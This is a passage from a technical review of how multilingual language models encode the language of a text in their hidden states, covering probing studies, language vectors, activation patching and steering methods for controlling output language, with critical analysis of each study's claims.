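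*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) is the most extensive study of last tokens. Kim and Lee trained probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese in every layer of six models. Average accuracy was around 20 percent, or chance, at the embedding, and between 93 and 99.8 percent after the first layer. They interpret the jump as a reorganisation in the first layer. A simpler explanation is that, before any attention block has run, the state at the last position depends only on the last token, which may be the same full stop or end marker in several languages. The first attention block lets that position draw on the rest of the sentence.

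Probes identify language accurately from last tokens, so averaging is not the only reason language looks so readable. But in the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 88 percent overall and 59 percent for Chinese, so Kim and Lee overstate how uniform their results are when they write that it exceeds 90 percent in all layers after the embedding. Averaged over that model's layers, a nonlinear probe identified Chinese 8.5 percentage points more often than the linear one.

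The number of languages matters for comparing scores. Picking the right language out of three requires about 1.6 bits of information, and out of 200 about 7.6, so an F1 of 0.88 on 200 languages is a much stronger result than 99 percent on three. Closely related languages are also harder to tell apart, especially if they share a script. Martins and Dunn's classifier scored 0.99 or 1.00 on Thai in every layer, but only 0.74 to 0.77 on Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari. No other language in the data uses the Thai script. On a collection of mainly regional Indonesian languages, Lopo and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score in the middle layer fell to 25.1, against 87.1 for the linear probe. They suspect that the model had seen little of these languages in training.

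### The drop in Sarvam-30B

One result does not fit this explanation. In a study of how Sarvam-30B refuses harmful requests, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The probe's accuracy was 99.6 percent at layer 1, 40 percent at layer 11 and 96 percent at layer 18, the last, compared with 17 percent for chance. Separability itself fell between layers 1 and 11, even though each of these languages normally has its own script, which should make the task easy.

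A probe can recover the prompt's language at layer 18. The later layers compute only from the hidden states at layer 11, at the same position and earlier ones, so those states must still contain information about the language. Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the middle of the network strips away the surface language therefore cannot be literally true. Identifying one of six equally likely languages requires 2.58 bits. By Fano's inequality, the probe's 96 percent accuracy at layer 18 implies that the state there contains at least 2.25 of those bits, while 40 percent accuracy at layer 11 implies at least 0.22. Because the information at layer 18 comes from layer 11, the layer 11 states together must also contain at least 2.25 bits, about ten times the minimum implied by the probe's accuracy at that layer.

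The missing information could be at other token positions, from which attention copies it later. It could also be at the same position in a form that the linear probe could not use, as some information about Chinese seems to be in GPT-OSS-20B. Kompella and Mahajan do not specify which position they probed, so their result does not favour either possibility. Running linear and nonlinear probes at every position would help settle this.

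Model size might also matter. Sarvam-30B and GPT-OSS-20B are much larger than the models studied by Lopo and colleagues and by Martins and Dunn, but both are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Two examples are too few to separate the effects of size, architecture and training data.

Models of similar size can differ in how distinct languages are at each layer, so there may be no single typical curve for language models. Bayazit and colleagues assigned hidden states to the nearest language cluster in several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In OLMo-2, an English-centred model, the clusters stayed distinct through almost all the layers. In Llama-2 and the multilingual Aya-23, they blurred soon after the input and became clearer again in the middle and later layers. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the four,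 they stayed blurred until late. Increasing the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21 made the assignments less confident but left the shapes of the curves largely intact.

### What a probe cannot show

Script probably contributes a good deal to some of these scores, as the contrast between Thai and Hindi suggests. Vocabulary and sentence length could also contribute.

A probe that detects language may not show which language-related fact the model has represented. In nearly all the experiments above, the text and its natural continuation were in the same language. A probe trained on such text cannot distinguish "this sentence is French" from "the next word should be French". An English request for a French answer would separate the two. The logit lens is also ambiguous, because the words it finds may belong to neither the text's language nor its continuation's. Zhong and colleagues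 studied LLM-jp, a model trained equally on English and Japanese. They found that its middle layers decoded more readily into Japanese than English when it had to produce Chinese, but more readily into English when it had to produce French.

A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this in Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. In each layer, he took the 150 directions along which the states varied most and picked the one that best separated Chinese from English sentences. He then removed that direction from one layer at a time while the model answered Chinese prompts. Normally, 89 percent of the characters in the answers were Chinese. Removing the direction from an early or middle layer left this figure unchanged, but removing it from layer 24 reduced it to about 18 percent, and the model answered mostly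 in English.

The direction is a good marker of language in the middle layers, but the model does not need it there to answer in Chinese. The middle layers may still use language information, because Srivastav removed only one direction from one layer, and the model could have rebuilt it later from other directions or other tokens.

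## Splitting hidden states into language and meaning

Removing a "language direction", as Srivastav did, makes sense only if a hidden state splits into one part for the language and another for the meaning. Most methods for splitting it start from averages over translated texts. Researchers call the two parts "separable", but they use the word for at least three properties, and evidence for one may not support the others.

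### Computing a language vector

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, split hidden states with a simple method that they devised to stop models from answering in the wrong language. They assume that the hidden states of two translations of the same text differ mainly because of the language. The method requires a collection of texts available in every language of some set L, and it has three steps at each layer.

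The first step averages the hidden states in each language. If D is the collection in language l, and h(x, p) is the hidden state of the p-th of the P tokens in text x, then

v(l) = (1/|D|) Σₓ (1/P) Σₚ h(x, p)

Sterz and colleagues leave out the marker that opens every input, since it probably encodes little about the language. The second step averages over the languages, which should leave only the content they share:

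c = (1/|L|) Σₗ v(l)

The third step subtracts this content to get the language vector:

r(l) = v(l) − c

Adding Spanish to the three-number model of cats and dogs gives a worked example:

| | cat | dog | Average v | Language vector r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 10, 1) | (5, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| French | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 10, −1) | (5, 5, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Spanish | (10, 0, −3) | (0, 10, −3) | (5, 5, −3) | (0, 0, −2) |

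The shared content c is (5, 5, −1). Subtracting the English language vector from the English "cat" and adding the Spanish language vector gives the Spanish "cat": (10, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 2) + (0, 0, −2) = (10, 0, −3).

The French vector is zero because French lies at the average of the three languages, although a probe could easily recognise French in this model. Without Spanish, the French vector would be (0, 0, −1). A language vector therefore describes a language relative to the others in the set. The difference between two language vectors does not depend on the set, because c cancels out.

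The texts need to be translations of each other. If the English texts were all about cats and the French ones all about dogs, the recipe would give English the vector (5, −5, 1), which encodes the animal far more strongly than the language.

### The assumption that language and meaning add

The recipe treats a hidden state as a sum. For a meaning m in language l,

h(m, l) = c + μ(m) + r(l) + ε(m, l)

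where μ(m) is the shift due to the meaning, r(l) the shift due to the language, and ε(m, l) whatever is left over. If the leftover term is always zero, averaging over meanings gives c + r(l), and the recipe recovers the language vector exactly. If it isn't zero, the recipe still returns a vector, and nothing in the arithmetic reveals that this vector fits some words badly.

Words without an exact translation are a problem. Indonesian has two words for "we", *kita*, which includes the listener, and *kami*, which does not. Suppose a model represents these words with two numbers, the first for whether the listener is included and the second for the language. English "we" is (0, 1), *kita* is (1, −1) and *kami* is (−1, −1). If moving other words from English to Indonesian means adding (0, −2), then doing the same to "we" gives (0, −1), halfway between the two Indonesian words. No other vector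 would do better, because adding a fixed vector to "we" always gives the same point, while the right Indonesian word depends on the context.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how large the leftover term is in the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. He took 101 basic words, such as "water", "night" and "we", in 135 languages, and divided the total squared variation of their vectors among the three terms:

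| Input | Meaning | Language | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

Mathewson concludes that the model's geometry is additive. That seems too strong, since the leftover is larger than the language shift in both rows. Some of the leftover may be error, because each concept has only one word per language, and English list entries like "bark" and "fly" have several senses. But it also follows a pattern we would expect from the "we" example. The vectors for pronouns and words like "this" had an average similarity of only 0.45 across languages, compared with 0.77 for words for people.

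Subtracting each language's average still helped a lot, so treating a hidden state as the sum of a language part and a meaning part is a useful, though rough, approximation. For words on their own, the subtraction raised the distance between different concepts from 1.15 to 2.46 times the distance between translations.

The language share fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent when Mathewson placed every foreign word in the same English sentence, "I saw a {word} near the river", although a tag in the input still named the word's own language. The size of the language shift evidently depends on the surrounding text, so a language vector computed from isolated words may not suit the same words in a sentence.

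### Readable, orthogonal and independently changeable

The language of a text can be readable from a hidden state by a linear probe. It can also be orthogonal to meaning, if the directions that distinguish languages are at right angles to those that distinguish meanings, and independently changeable, if an experimenter can change it without changing the meaning.

An experimenter can replace the language of a hidden state without changing its meaning even if the language direction is not orthogonal to meaning, but deleting that direction also removes some of the differences in meaning. Suppose the English "dog" is (0, 0) and "cat" is (4, 0), while the French words are (3, 3) and (7, 3). The language shift, (3, 3), is not at right angles to the difference between the animals, (4, 0), but adding it to either English word gives exactly the French one. Deleting the language direction by ordinary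 projection moves both words for "dog" to (0, 0) and both words for "cat" to (2, −2), which halves the squared distance between the animals from 16 to 8.

Orthogonality is also weak evidence that the model is organised in any special way, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.016 (1/√4096) in magnitude. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this observation weakened earlier claims about orthogonal concepts.

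Testing whether language and meaning can be changed independently requires an intervention, and the result can depend on the size of the model. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about coloured shapes in pictures. The experimenters copied the outputs of 16 attention heads from a run in one language into a run in another language about a different picture. The answer switched language but kept its own concept in 95.3 percent of cases in the 8-billion-parameter model, 93.0 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model and only 23.7 percent in the 2-billion-parameter model. In 55.7 percent of cases, the smallest model instead gave the other run's word, so the concept changed along with the language. Without any intervention, the smallest model answered in the right language 97.5 percent of the time. It can therefore answer in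 the right language without separating language from concepts in those heads, though it may separate them elsewhere.

### Multilingual BERT and XLM-R

In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) looked for the part of a hidden state that identifies language in multilingual BERT, which Google had trained to fill in masked words in 104 languages. They trained a linear classifier to identify a word's language from its hidden state, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this for 20 rounds. The deleted directions form what they call the language-identity subspace. Projection splits every hidden state into one part inside this subspace and another outside it. Projection always produces orthogonal parts, so their orthogonality is not evidence about BERT.

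Gonen and colleagues clustered last-layer hidden states and scored how well the clusters matched the languages, with 100 being a perfect match. The full states scored 80.5, the parts inside the language subspace 90.4 and the parts outside it 11.4. The researchers then removed the language part from the hidden states of English words and from the model's output vectors. The share of English words among the ten most likely predictions fell from 78 to 41 percent, while the predictions' average similarity in meaning to the original word fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. For "mother", the Russian and Greek words for mother entered the top ten, and "father" and "native" dropped out.

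Gonen and colleagues also tried translating English words by subtracting the English average from a word's vector, adding another language's average and looking up the nearest word. The nearest word was the right translation 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent without the shift. When asked to complete a sentence such as "The word 'cat' in French is", the model succeeded 44.9 percent of the time. They infer that the model stores most of its translation knowledge in a non-linear form. The comparison is not quite fair, since completing the sentence uses the whole network and the shift uses only one vector, but it still shows that a single shift per language captures a small part of what the model can do.

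Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, extended the question to 88 languages in XLM-R, a similar model. For each language, they computed the average hidden state and the directions along which the states varied most, typically 335 of 768. If languages differ mainly in their averages, the directions found for one language should also fit another. To test this, they projected the states of one language onto another language's directions and measured how well the model still predicted masked words. Predictions became much worse when they centred the projection on the other language's average. When they centred it on the language's own average, predictions were only moderately worse in the middle layers than with the language's own directions. In layers 6 to 11, after subtracting each language's average, the typical difference between two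 languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

This is good evidence that the hidden states for different languages form clouds with similar shapes in different places. It doesn't show that translations occupy matching positions in them, because two clouds can have the same shape even if "cat" and "chat" are at opposite ends.

Chang and colleagues then looked for the axes that best separate the languages. Along the axes found at layer 8, the languages were arranged in nearly the same way in layers 5 to 9, so the middle layers seem to leave this information largely unchanged. Related languages were close together along these axes, whereas the earliest layers and the last one grouped languages more by script. The axes affect the model's predictions, since shifting hidden states from one language's average to another's made the model predict more words of the second language.

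Other axes encoded a token's position or part of speech in much the same way in every language, and were often orthogonal to each other and to the language axes. Chang and colleagues caution that this orthogonality might only reflect the large number of dimensions and their choice of features that were unlikely to be correlated. They also suspect that the language axes partly encode differences in topic, because their texts came from the web and were not translations of each other.

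### How many dimensions language takes up

Estimates of the size of the part of a hidden state that encodes language range from a single direction to hundreds of coordinates, mostly because the methods count different things. If languages differ only in their average hidden state, one direction is enough to describe the difference between two languages, and at most ten are enough for eleven. Mathewson's 135 language shifts had an effective dimension of about 13, because many of them were alike, while the 101 concepts had an effective dimension of about 39.

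In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 50 sentences and their translations. Using only a text's position along the first direction, they could distinguish English from Spanish with 95 percent accuracy, from Chinese and Hindi with 98 percent, and from Russian with 99 percent.

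Goncharov and colleagues then gave the model texts that switched from English to another language halfway, and adjusted this direction to bring the model's predictions closer to those for pure English. This narrowed the gap by 42 percent for Chinese and 8 percent for Spanish. No adjustment helped for Hindi, even though the direction identified Hindi almost perfectly. They suggest that language and meaning interact non-linearly.

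*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) identifies individual coordinates of the hidden state, rather than directions, which can combine all the coordinates. It averages the hidden states of about 50 sentences and selects the coordinates that differ most, either between English and the target language in the last layer or between a middle layer and the last layer for the target language alone. Overwriting these coordinates in a middle layer makes the model switch language.

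In Llama-2-7B, the paper estimates that around 100 of the 4,096 coordinates are essential, but it uses 400 for the best balance of language control and translation quality. Overwriting more coordinates made the model produce the target language more often but translate less accurately, so some of them probably also encode meaning, which overwriting destroys. The two selection methods shared 78 percent of their top 50 coordinates but only 45 percent of their top 400, which also suggests that the highest-ranked coordinates are more reliable than the rest.

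Languages share many of these coordinates. Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400, French and Spanish 152, and French and Japanese 88, while two random sets of 400 would share about 39. However, these counts come from comparing a middle layer with the last one, and some coordinates may grow with depth regardless of language, so the extra overlap between related languages is better evidence than the total overlap.

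Sparse autoencoders offer another way to isolate the language part. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) applied one to the sentence vectors of a multilingual search model and identified the features associated with language. In two-dimensional plots, keeping only those features made sentences group clearly by language, while suppressing them made the languages mix more. Such plots distort distances, so they give only a rough idea of the effect's size.

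In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small subspace contains all the language information. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters maths problems in eleven languages. At each layer, they built a ten-dimensional subspace from the average last-token state in each language. On a second set of problems, this subspace captured between 24 and 45 percent of the squared difference between the hidden states of translations in the middle layers where it did worst. In two of the four models, ten high-variance directions chosen without language labels captured more.

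They next removed the subspace and tried to identify the language again. In three models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell from 100 percent to between 24 and 36 percent. In the fourth, it was still 95 percent. But a probe trained after the removal identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time, in every model and at every layer. Checking only the old probe could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that most of the language information was gone.

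This is consistent with the theorem in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess once all classes have the same average. The removal makes the eleven averages equal only on the problems that Punglia and colleagues used to build the subspace. On the second set, the averages must have differed in other directions as well. A subspace built from one collection of texts can therefore miss language information in another, even when both consist of maths problems.

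### Language families under an adjusted inner product

The angle between two language directions depends on how one measures it. If a model's vectors vary enormously along one coordinate, most pairs of directions will have large values there and look similar for that reason alone. A covariance-adjusted inner product corrects for this by giving less weight to directions along which the vectors vary a lot:

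⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.98. If the output vectors have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the adjusted product is (10 × 10)/100 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, so the directions are perpendicular under this product.

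Park, Choe and Veitch introduced this measure in 2024 as a "causal inner product". They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, a definition that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In their framework, causally separable concepts have perpendicular directions. "Causal" refers to causal separability, and computing the product does not involve intervening on the model.

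*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied the measure to four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 language pairs, Marinov and colleagues averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words to get a direction. When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were nearly perpendicular in most cases. Random directions would also be nearly perpendicular, so Marinov and colleagues base their argument on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. For example, French and Spanish texts differed noticeably along the direction from Italian to Portuguese, although neither French nor Spanish was used to compute it.

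They judge the match with linguistic kinship from a chart of the overlaps. Mathewson's translation model provides firmer, numerical evidence. Within branches of language families, the distance between two languages' vectors correlated at 0.65 with how different their words sound. The correlation was still about 0.6 among pairs that use different scripts, so shared spelling cannot fully explain it. But over all 88 languages in that comparison, it was at most 0.24.

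Marinov and colleagues also report that languages of one family form a simplex, which is a triangle for three points and a tetrahedron for four. English, German, Dutch and Swedish formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a direction for Germanic languages in general. This would fit a hierarchy in which one direction marks the family and others distinguish its members, but it is weak evidence for one. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* argues that a similar perpendicularity result for categories such as mammals and animals is close to trivial in high dimensions. Closer relatives were also nearer to each other within the shape, which is more informative.

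Part of the overlap between directions comes from spelling conventions. Directions involving German overlapped with one for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises every noun. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study cannot separate language from script. It also examined output vectors instead of the middle layers where meaning converges across languages. Adding a language direction to the model's internal state made words in that language more likely, but gave only limited control over the text the model then wrote.

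## Changing the output language by editing hidden states

Experimenters test whether a model uses its language directions by changing its hidden states while it runs and checking which language it outputs. Several teams have reliably switched the output language this way, but the effect on the answers' content is more mixed.

### Patching language and concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to find where the output language and the content of a translation enter the computation. Each prompt gave Llama 2 7B five example translations and a new word to translate. For instance, the first prompt in a pair asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the second asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. The team copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the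 same layer of the second prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's next word, averaging the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | second prompt | second prompt |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | second prompt | first prompt |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | first prompt | first prompt |

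Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state changes the language of the answer but not the concept. By then the last position encodes the output language, which the model can work out from the five examples. Attention brings in the meaning of the new word only from about layer 16.

Dumas and colleagues got "book" in Chinese by patching a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. This worked as long as the patch began at layer 15 or below. Patches that began at higher layers had no effect because the model had already copied the word's information to the last position in the prompt.

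An experimenter can therefore change either the language or the concept. This works because the two reach the last position at different layers. From layer 17 on, the last position contains both, and copying its state transfers both, so these two experiments do not show that language and meaning can be separated within one hidden state.

Another experiment by Dumas and colleagues comes closer to testing whether concept and language are separable. They averaged the states for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt. If each state combines a shared concept with a language part, the concept should survive averaging. If the model instead has a separate translation route for each pair of languages, each with its own representation of "book", the average should be a useless mixture. Patching in the average raised the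 probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not, so the gain did not come simply from averaging out noise. However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may account for part of the gain.

Averaging over languages also helped in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and they note that they did not try words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no counterpart in most languages. The order in which a model determines the output language and the concept may also depend on the task. In a parallel study of factual recall, Fierro and colleagues found that the concept came first.

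### Steering step by step

Patching needs a second prompt for every edit, whereas steering needs only a fixed vector for each language. Sterz and colleagues steer with the language vectors r described earlier, which they computed from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences. For a prompt in language s and an answer in language t, they replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h + α (r(t) − r(s)) / |r(t) − r(s)|

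Subtracting r(s) pushes the state away from the language of the prompt. The division gives the vector a length of 1, so α alone sets the strength of the edit. The method edits every layer and every token except the marker that opens the input. If the answer should be in the same language as the prompt, the method adds only that language's vector. It can also rescale each edited state to its original length, in case states of unusual length disrupt the later layers.

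A steering method has to produce the right language and keep the content. For the language, an automatic classifier labels each line of the answer, and the line-level pass rate is the percentage of lines in the requested language. For the content, Sterz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers to a set of factual questions. The questions were in seven languages other than English, with an instruction to answer in a different language:

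| Model | Lines in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% → 93.7% | 16.6% → 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0% → 88.1% | 27.8% → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% → 76.1% | 17.9% → 27.4% |

On another benchmark, with prompts in English, steering raised the share of lines that Llama wrote in the requested language from 91.0 to 97.9 percent.

An answer counts as correct only if it is in the requested language, so steering could raise the second column just by correcting the language. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough idea of how good the right-language answers are. With steering, this ratio falls from 50 to 27 percent for Llama, from 48 to 36 percent for Qwen and from 50 to 36 percent for Gemma. The additional right-language answers may be to questions the models already found harder, but the figures do not support the claim in the paper's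 title that steering works "without sacrificing task performance".

Sterz and colleagues also report that steering changed Llama's accuracy on translated multiple-choice questions by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the model only had to write the chosen option on those questions. Adding a small correction trained on 4,400 examples raised Llama's correct answers to 40.6 percent and controlled the language about as well.

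One of their examples shows that an edit can also change the content of an answer. They asked Llama in German which star is nearest to Earth and told it to answer in French. Llama named Proxima Centauri in German without steering, but named the Sun in ungrammatical French with steering.

Steering can also set the output language without an instruction. When Sterz and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompts and used only the vector, Llama and Gemma produced the target language more often than with the instruction alone.

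### Damage to fluency and meaning

Lopo and colleagues edited only the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, to select 100 directions. They averaged each language's hidden states along those directions, mapped the averages back to the full hidden-state space and added the difference between two languages' averages to the model's hidden state. With English prompts that asked for another language, the line-level pass rate rose from 19.8 to 85.1 percent. Putting five examples in the prompt instead raised it only to 50.6 percent.

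Vectors from the original model gave a pass rate of 85.3 percent when applied to a version trained further to follow instructions, compared with 86.8 percent for vectors computed from that version itself. The further training apparently left the language directions mostly intact.

The quality of the answers is harder to assess. Native speakers rated 30 answers from 1 to 5, and Lopo and colleagues compared the steered model with an unsteered one that received its prompts in the target language:

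| | Naturalness | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian prompt, unsteered | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| English prompt, steered to Indonesian | 2.77 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Thai prompt, unsteered | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| English prompt, steered to Thai | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The Thai answers score close to the minimum with or without steering, so tests on this small model could hardly have shown that steering preserves meaning in Thai. Lopo and colleagues report that steering raised the average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 6.5 to 10.7. But their table gives Thai, Turkish and Japanese the same steered score, 15.97, which looks like a copying error.

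A language classifier cannot detect this kind of damage. An Indonesian user's prompt asked for an email to a lawyer about a red-light ticket, but the model, steered towards English, produced a rambling passage about a tug of war between two candidates. The classifier would count this output as a success because it is in English.

### A comparison of steering methods

*CLaS-Bench* scores language and relevance together. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, with translations that native speakers corrected. For each target language, the model receives all 70 questions in all 32 languages, which makes 2,240 prompts. F is the share of answers in the target language. R is the average relevance, for which another language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The final score is their harmonic mean:

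S = 2FR / (F + R)

If every answer is in the right language but the relevance is only 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the target languages and multiplied by 100:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 |
| Changing individual language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
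| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference of means over SAE features | 42.3 |
| Direction from LDA | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 15.1 |

The simplest method worked best. It averaged the hidden states over 10 million tokens of web text in each language, subtracted the source-language average from the target-language average, and added the difference to the hidden state at one layer.

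*CLaS-Bench* suggests that the classifier-based methods overfit their training data. A more basic reason may be that the direction that best separates two languages does not necessarily lead from one to the other. Suppose the average French state differs from the average English one by (4, 1), and that within each language the first coordinate has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 0.25. LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.25, 4). This works for classification because the second coordinate is more reliable. But adding multiples of (0.25, 4) to an English state changes the second coordinate 16 times as much as the first, so the state never gets close to the French ones.

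This would also explain why LDA worked for Lopo and colleagues, who used it only to choose a subspace and took the difference of means within it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. LDA had only 100,000 tokens per language, and SAEs were available for only five layers. The benchmark's version of principal component analysis amplifies the directions along which target-language states vary most. Its low score is unsurprising because it includes no direction from one language towards another.

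Difference of means also failed in some languages that the model could write when instructed. It scored 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian, while an instruction written in English scored 68.7 and 80.3. Both methods did badly for Tibetan, where difference of means scored 8.5 and the instruction scored 33.5. The instruction failed most clearly when the target was English, scoring only 7.1, compared with 95.9 for difference of means. For example, the model answered a Russian question in Russian despite the instruction "Respond in English".

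The best vector length depends on the layer. In early layers, a vector of length 1 was enough for a score above 80, and a much longer one made the text incoherent. Around layer 20, the best length was 5. This fits the growth of the residual stream with depth.

### Steering with SAE features

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found in *LangFIR* that many SAE features that respond to every German sentence also respond to text in other languages, because they detect things like punctuation and spacing. A vector built from all the features that respond to German therefore contains a lot that has nothing to do with German. SAEs may have scored low for this reason, rather than because they capture language poorly.

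The solution was to run 100 sentences in the target language and 100 strings of random tokens through the model, then keep the features that were active in every sentence but not in every random string. This usually left fewer than five features per language. The steering vector is the sum of these features' directions, each weighted by the feature's average activation.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on twelve languages in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 3 models. The prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, and the score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by their BLEU score. The filtered features averaged 21.8 and difference of means 20.5, but naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. When the models had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, naming the language scored only 10.8,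 because the models almost always answered in English anyway. Difference of means scored 18.9 and the filtered features 19.4. The filtered features did only slightly better than difference of means, but few features were needed to match it.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers a different explanation for the trouble with SAEs, which is that most are trained on English text. It compares two sets of SAEs that differ only in their training data, one trained on English and the other on 21 languages. The multilingual set steered better, clearly in Gemma-2-9B but only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs, produced almost no steering. But Wong and colleagues also used Llama Scope on Llama, and their filtered features scored 23.4, compared with 4.7 for difference of means over all its features. English-heavy training therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because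 Llama Scope had usable language features once the others were removed.

### Choosing the layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a rule for choosing the layer before doing any steering. Its premise is that a good layer needs both alignment, or structure that the languages share, and separability, or differences between them. At each layer, the method computes the correlations between the vectors of the 21 languages and the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. Then

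alignment = largest λ / sum of all λ

separability = 1 − alignment

The rule selects the layers where the two are equal, which were layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. When the steering language differed from the prompt language, these layers gave the best combination of language control and translation quality.

The two criteria are equivalent, because separability is defined as one minus alignment. The rule in effect chooses layers where alignment is 0.5, a threshold that the paper does not claim is uniquely best.

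The first eigenvalue also probably does not measure shared structure. Each language vector is the average for one language minus the average for all the others, so the vectors sum to zero with suitable weights and cannot all point the same way. If two languages had the vector v and two others had −v, alignment would be 1, even though the dominant pattern would be a contrast between two groups.

The rule may still be useful in practice, but it has been tested on only two models. The best layer also depends on the task. When the steering language matched the prompt's language, steering worked better in Llama the later it was applied, but in Gemma it worked better in earlier layers.

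### Controlling a model and explaining it

A direction that can switch the output language may not be one the model normally relies on, or may be only one of several. Wong and colleagues therefore also removed a language's two strongest features from one layer of Llama at a time. Removing the Portuguese features made the model much worse at predicting Portuguese text but had little effect on other languages, and removing the German features did the same for German. The damage was generally greatest in the later layers, which fits Srivastav's finding that Qwen stopped answering in Chinese only when he removed a language direction from the last layer.

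This is good evidence that the model normally uses these features. It is less clear what it uses them for, because a higher loss could mean that the model drifted into another language or that it got worse at predicting Portuguese words. Removing the English features had almost no effect in most layers, even though the model can write English. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is spread over many features that also encode general concepts. Another possibility is that English is the model's default language and needs little marking.

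An edit can succeed without working the way its designers describe. Goncharov and colleagues describe their method for texts that switch language halfway as removing the language component of the hidden state, by subtracting s times that component. But the best values of s were negative (−2.9 for Chinese, −2.2 for Russian and −1.4 for Spanish), so the edit worked by enlarging the component to between 2.4 and 3.9 times its original size.

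### Language confusion

Language confusion occurs when a model answers in a language the user did not ask for, or switches language partway through. It can affect a whole answer, a line or a single word. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4o wrote 12 percent of its lines in the wrong language when English prompts asked for Portuguese.

Steering works on confused models because they can usually write in the right language but fail to select it. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at points where the candidates for the next token included one in a different language from the previous token. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.7 percent of the time, so always choosing the most likely token would not have prevented the error. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3 percent of the time. Blocking tokens from unwanted languages is therefore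 often enough to prevent the error without editing the hidden states.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces language confusion to the last layers, where the model converts a concept into a word in the target language. The activity of certain neurons there predicts whether the conversion will succeed.

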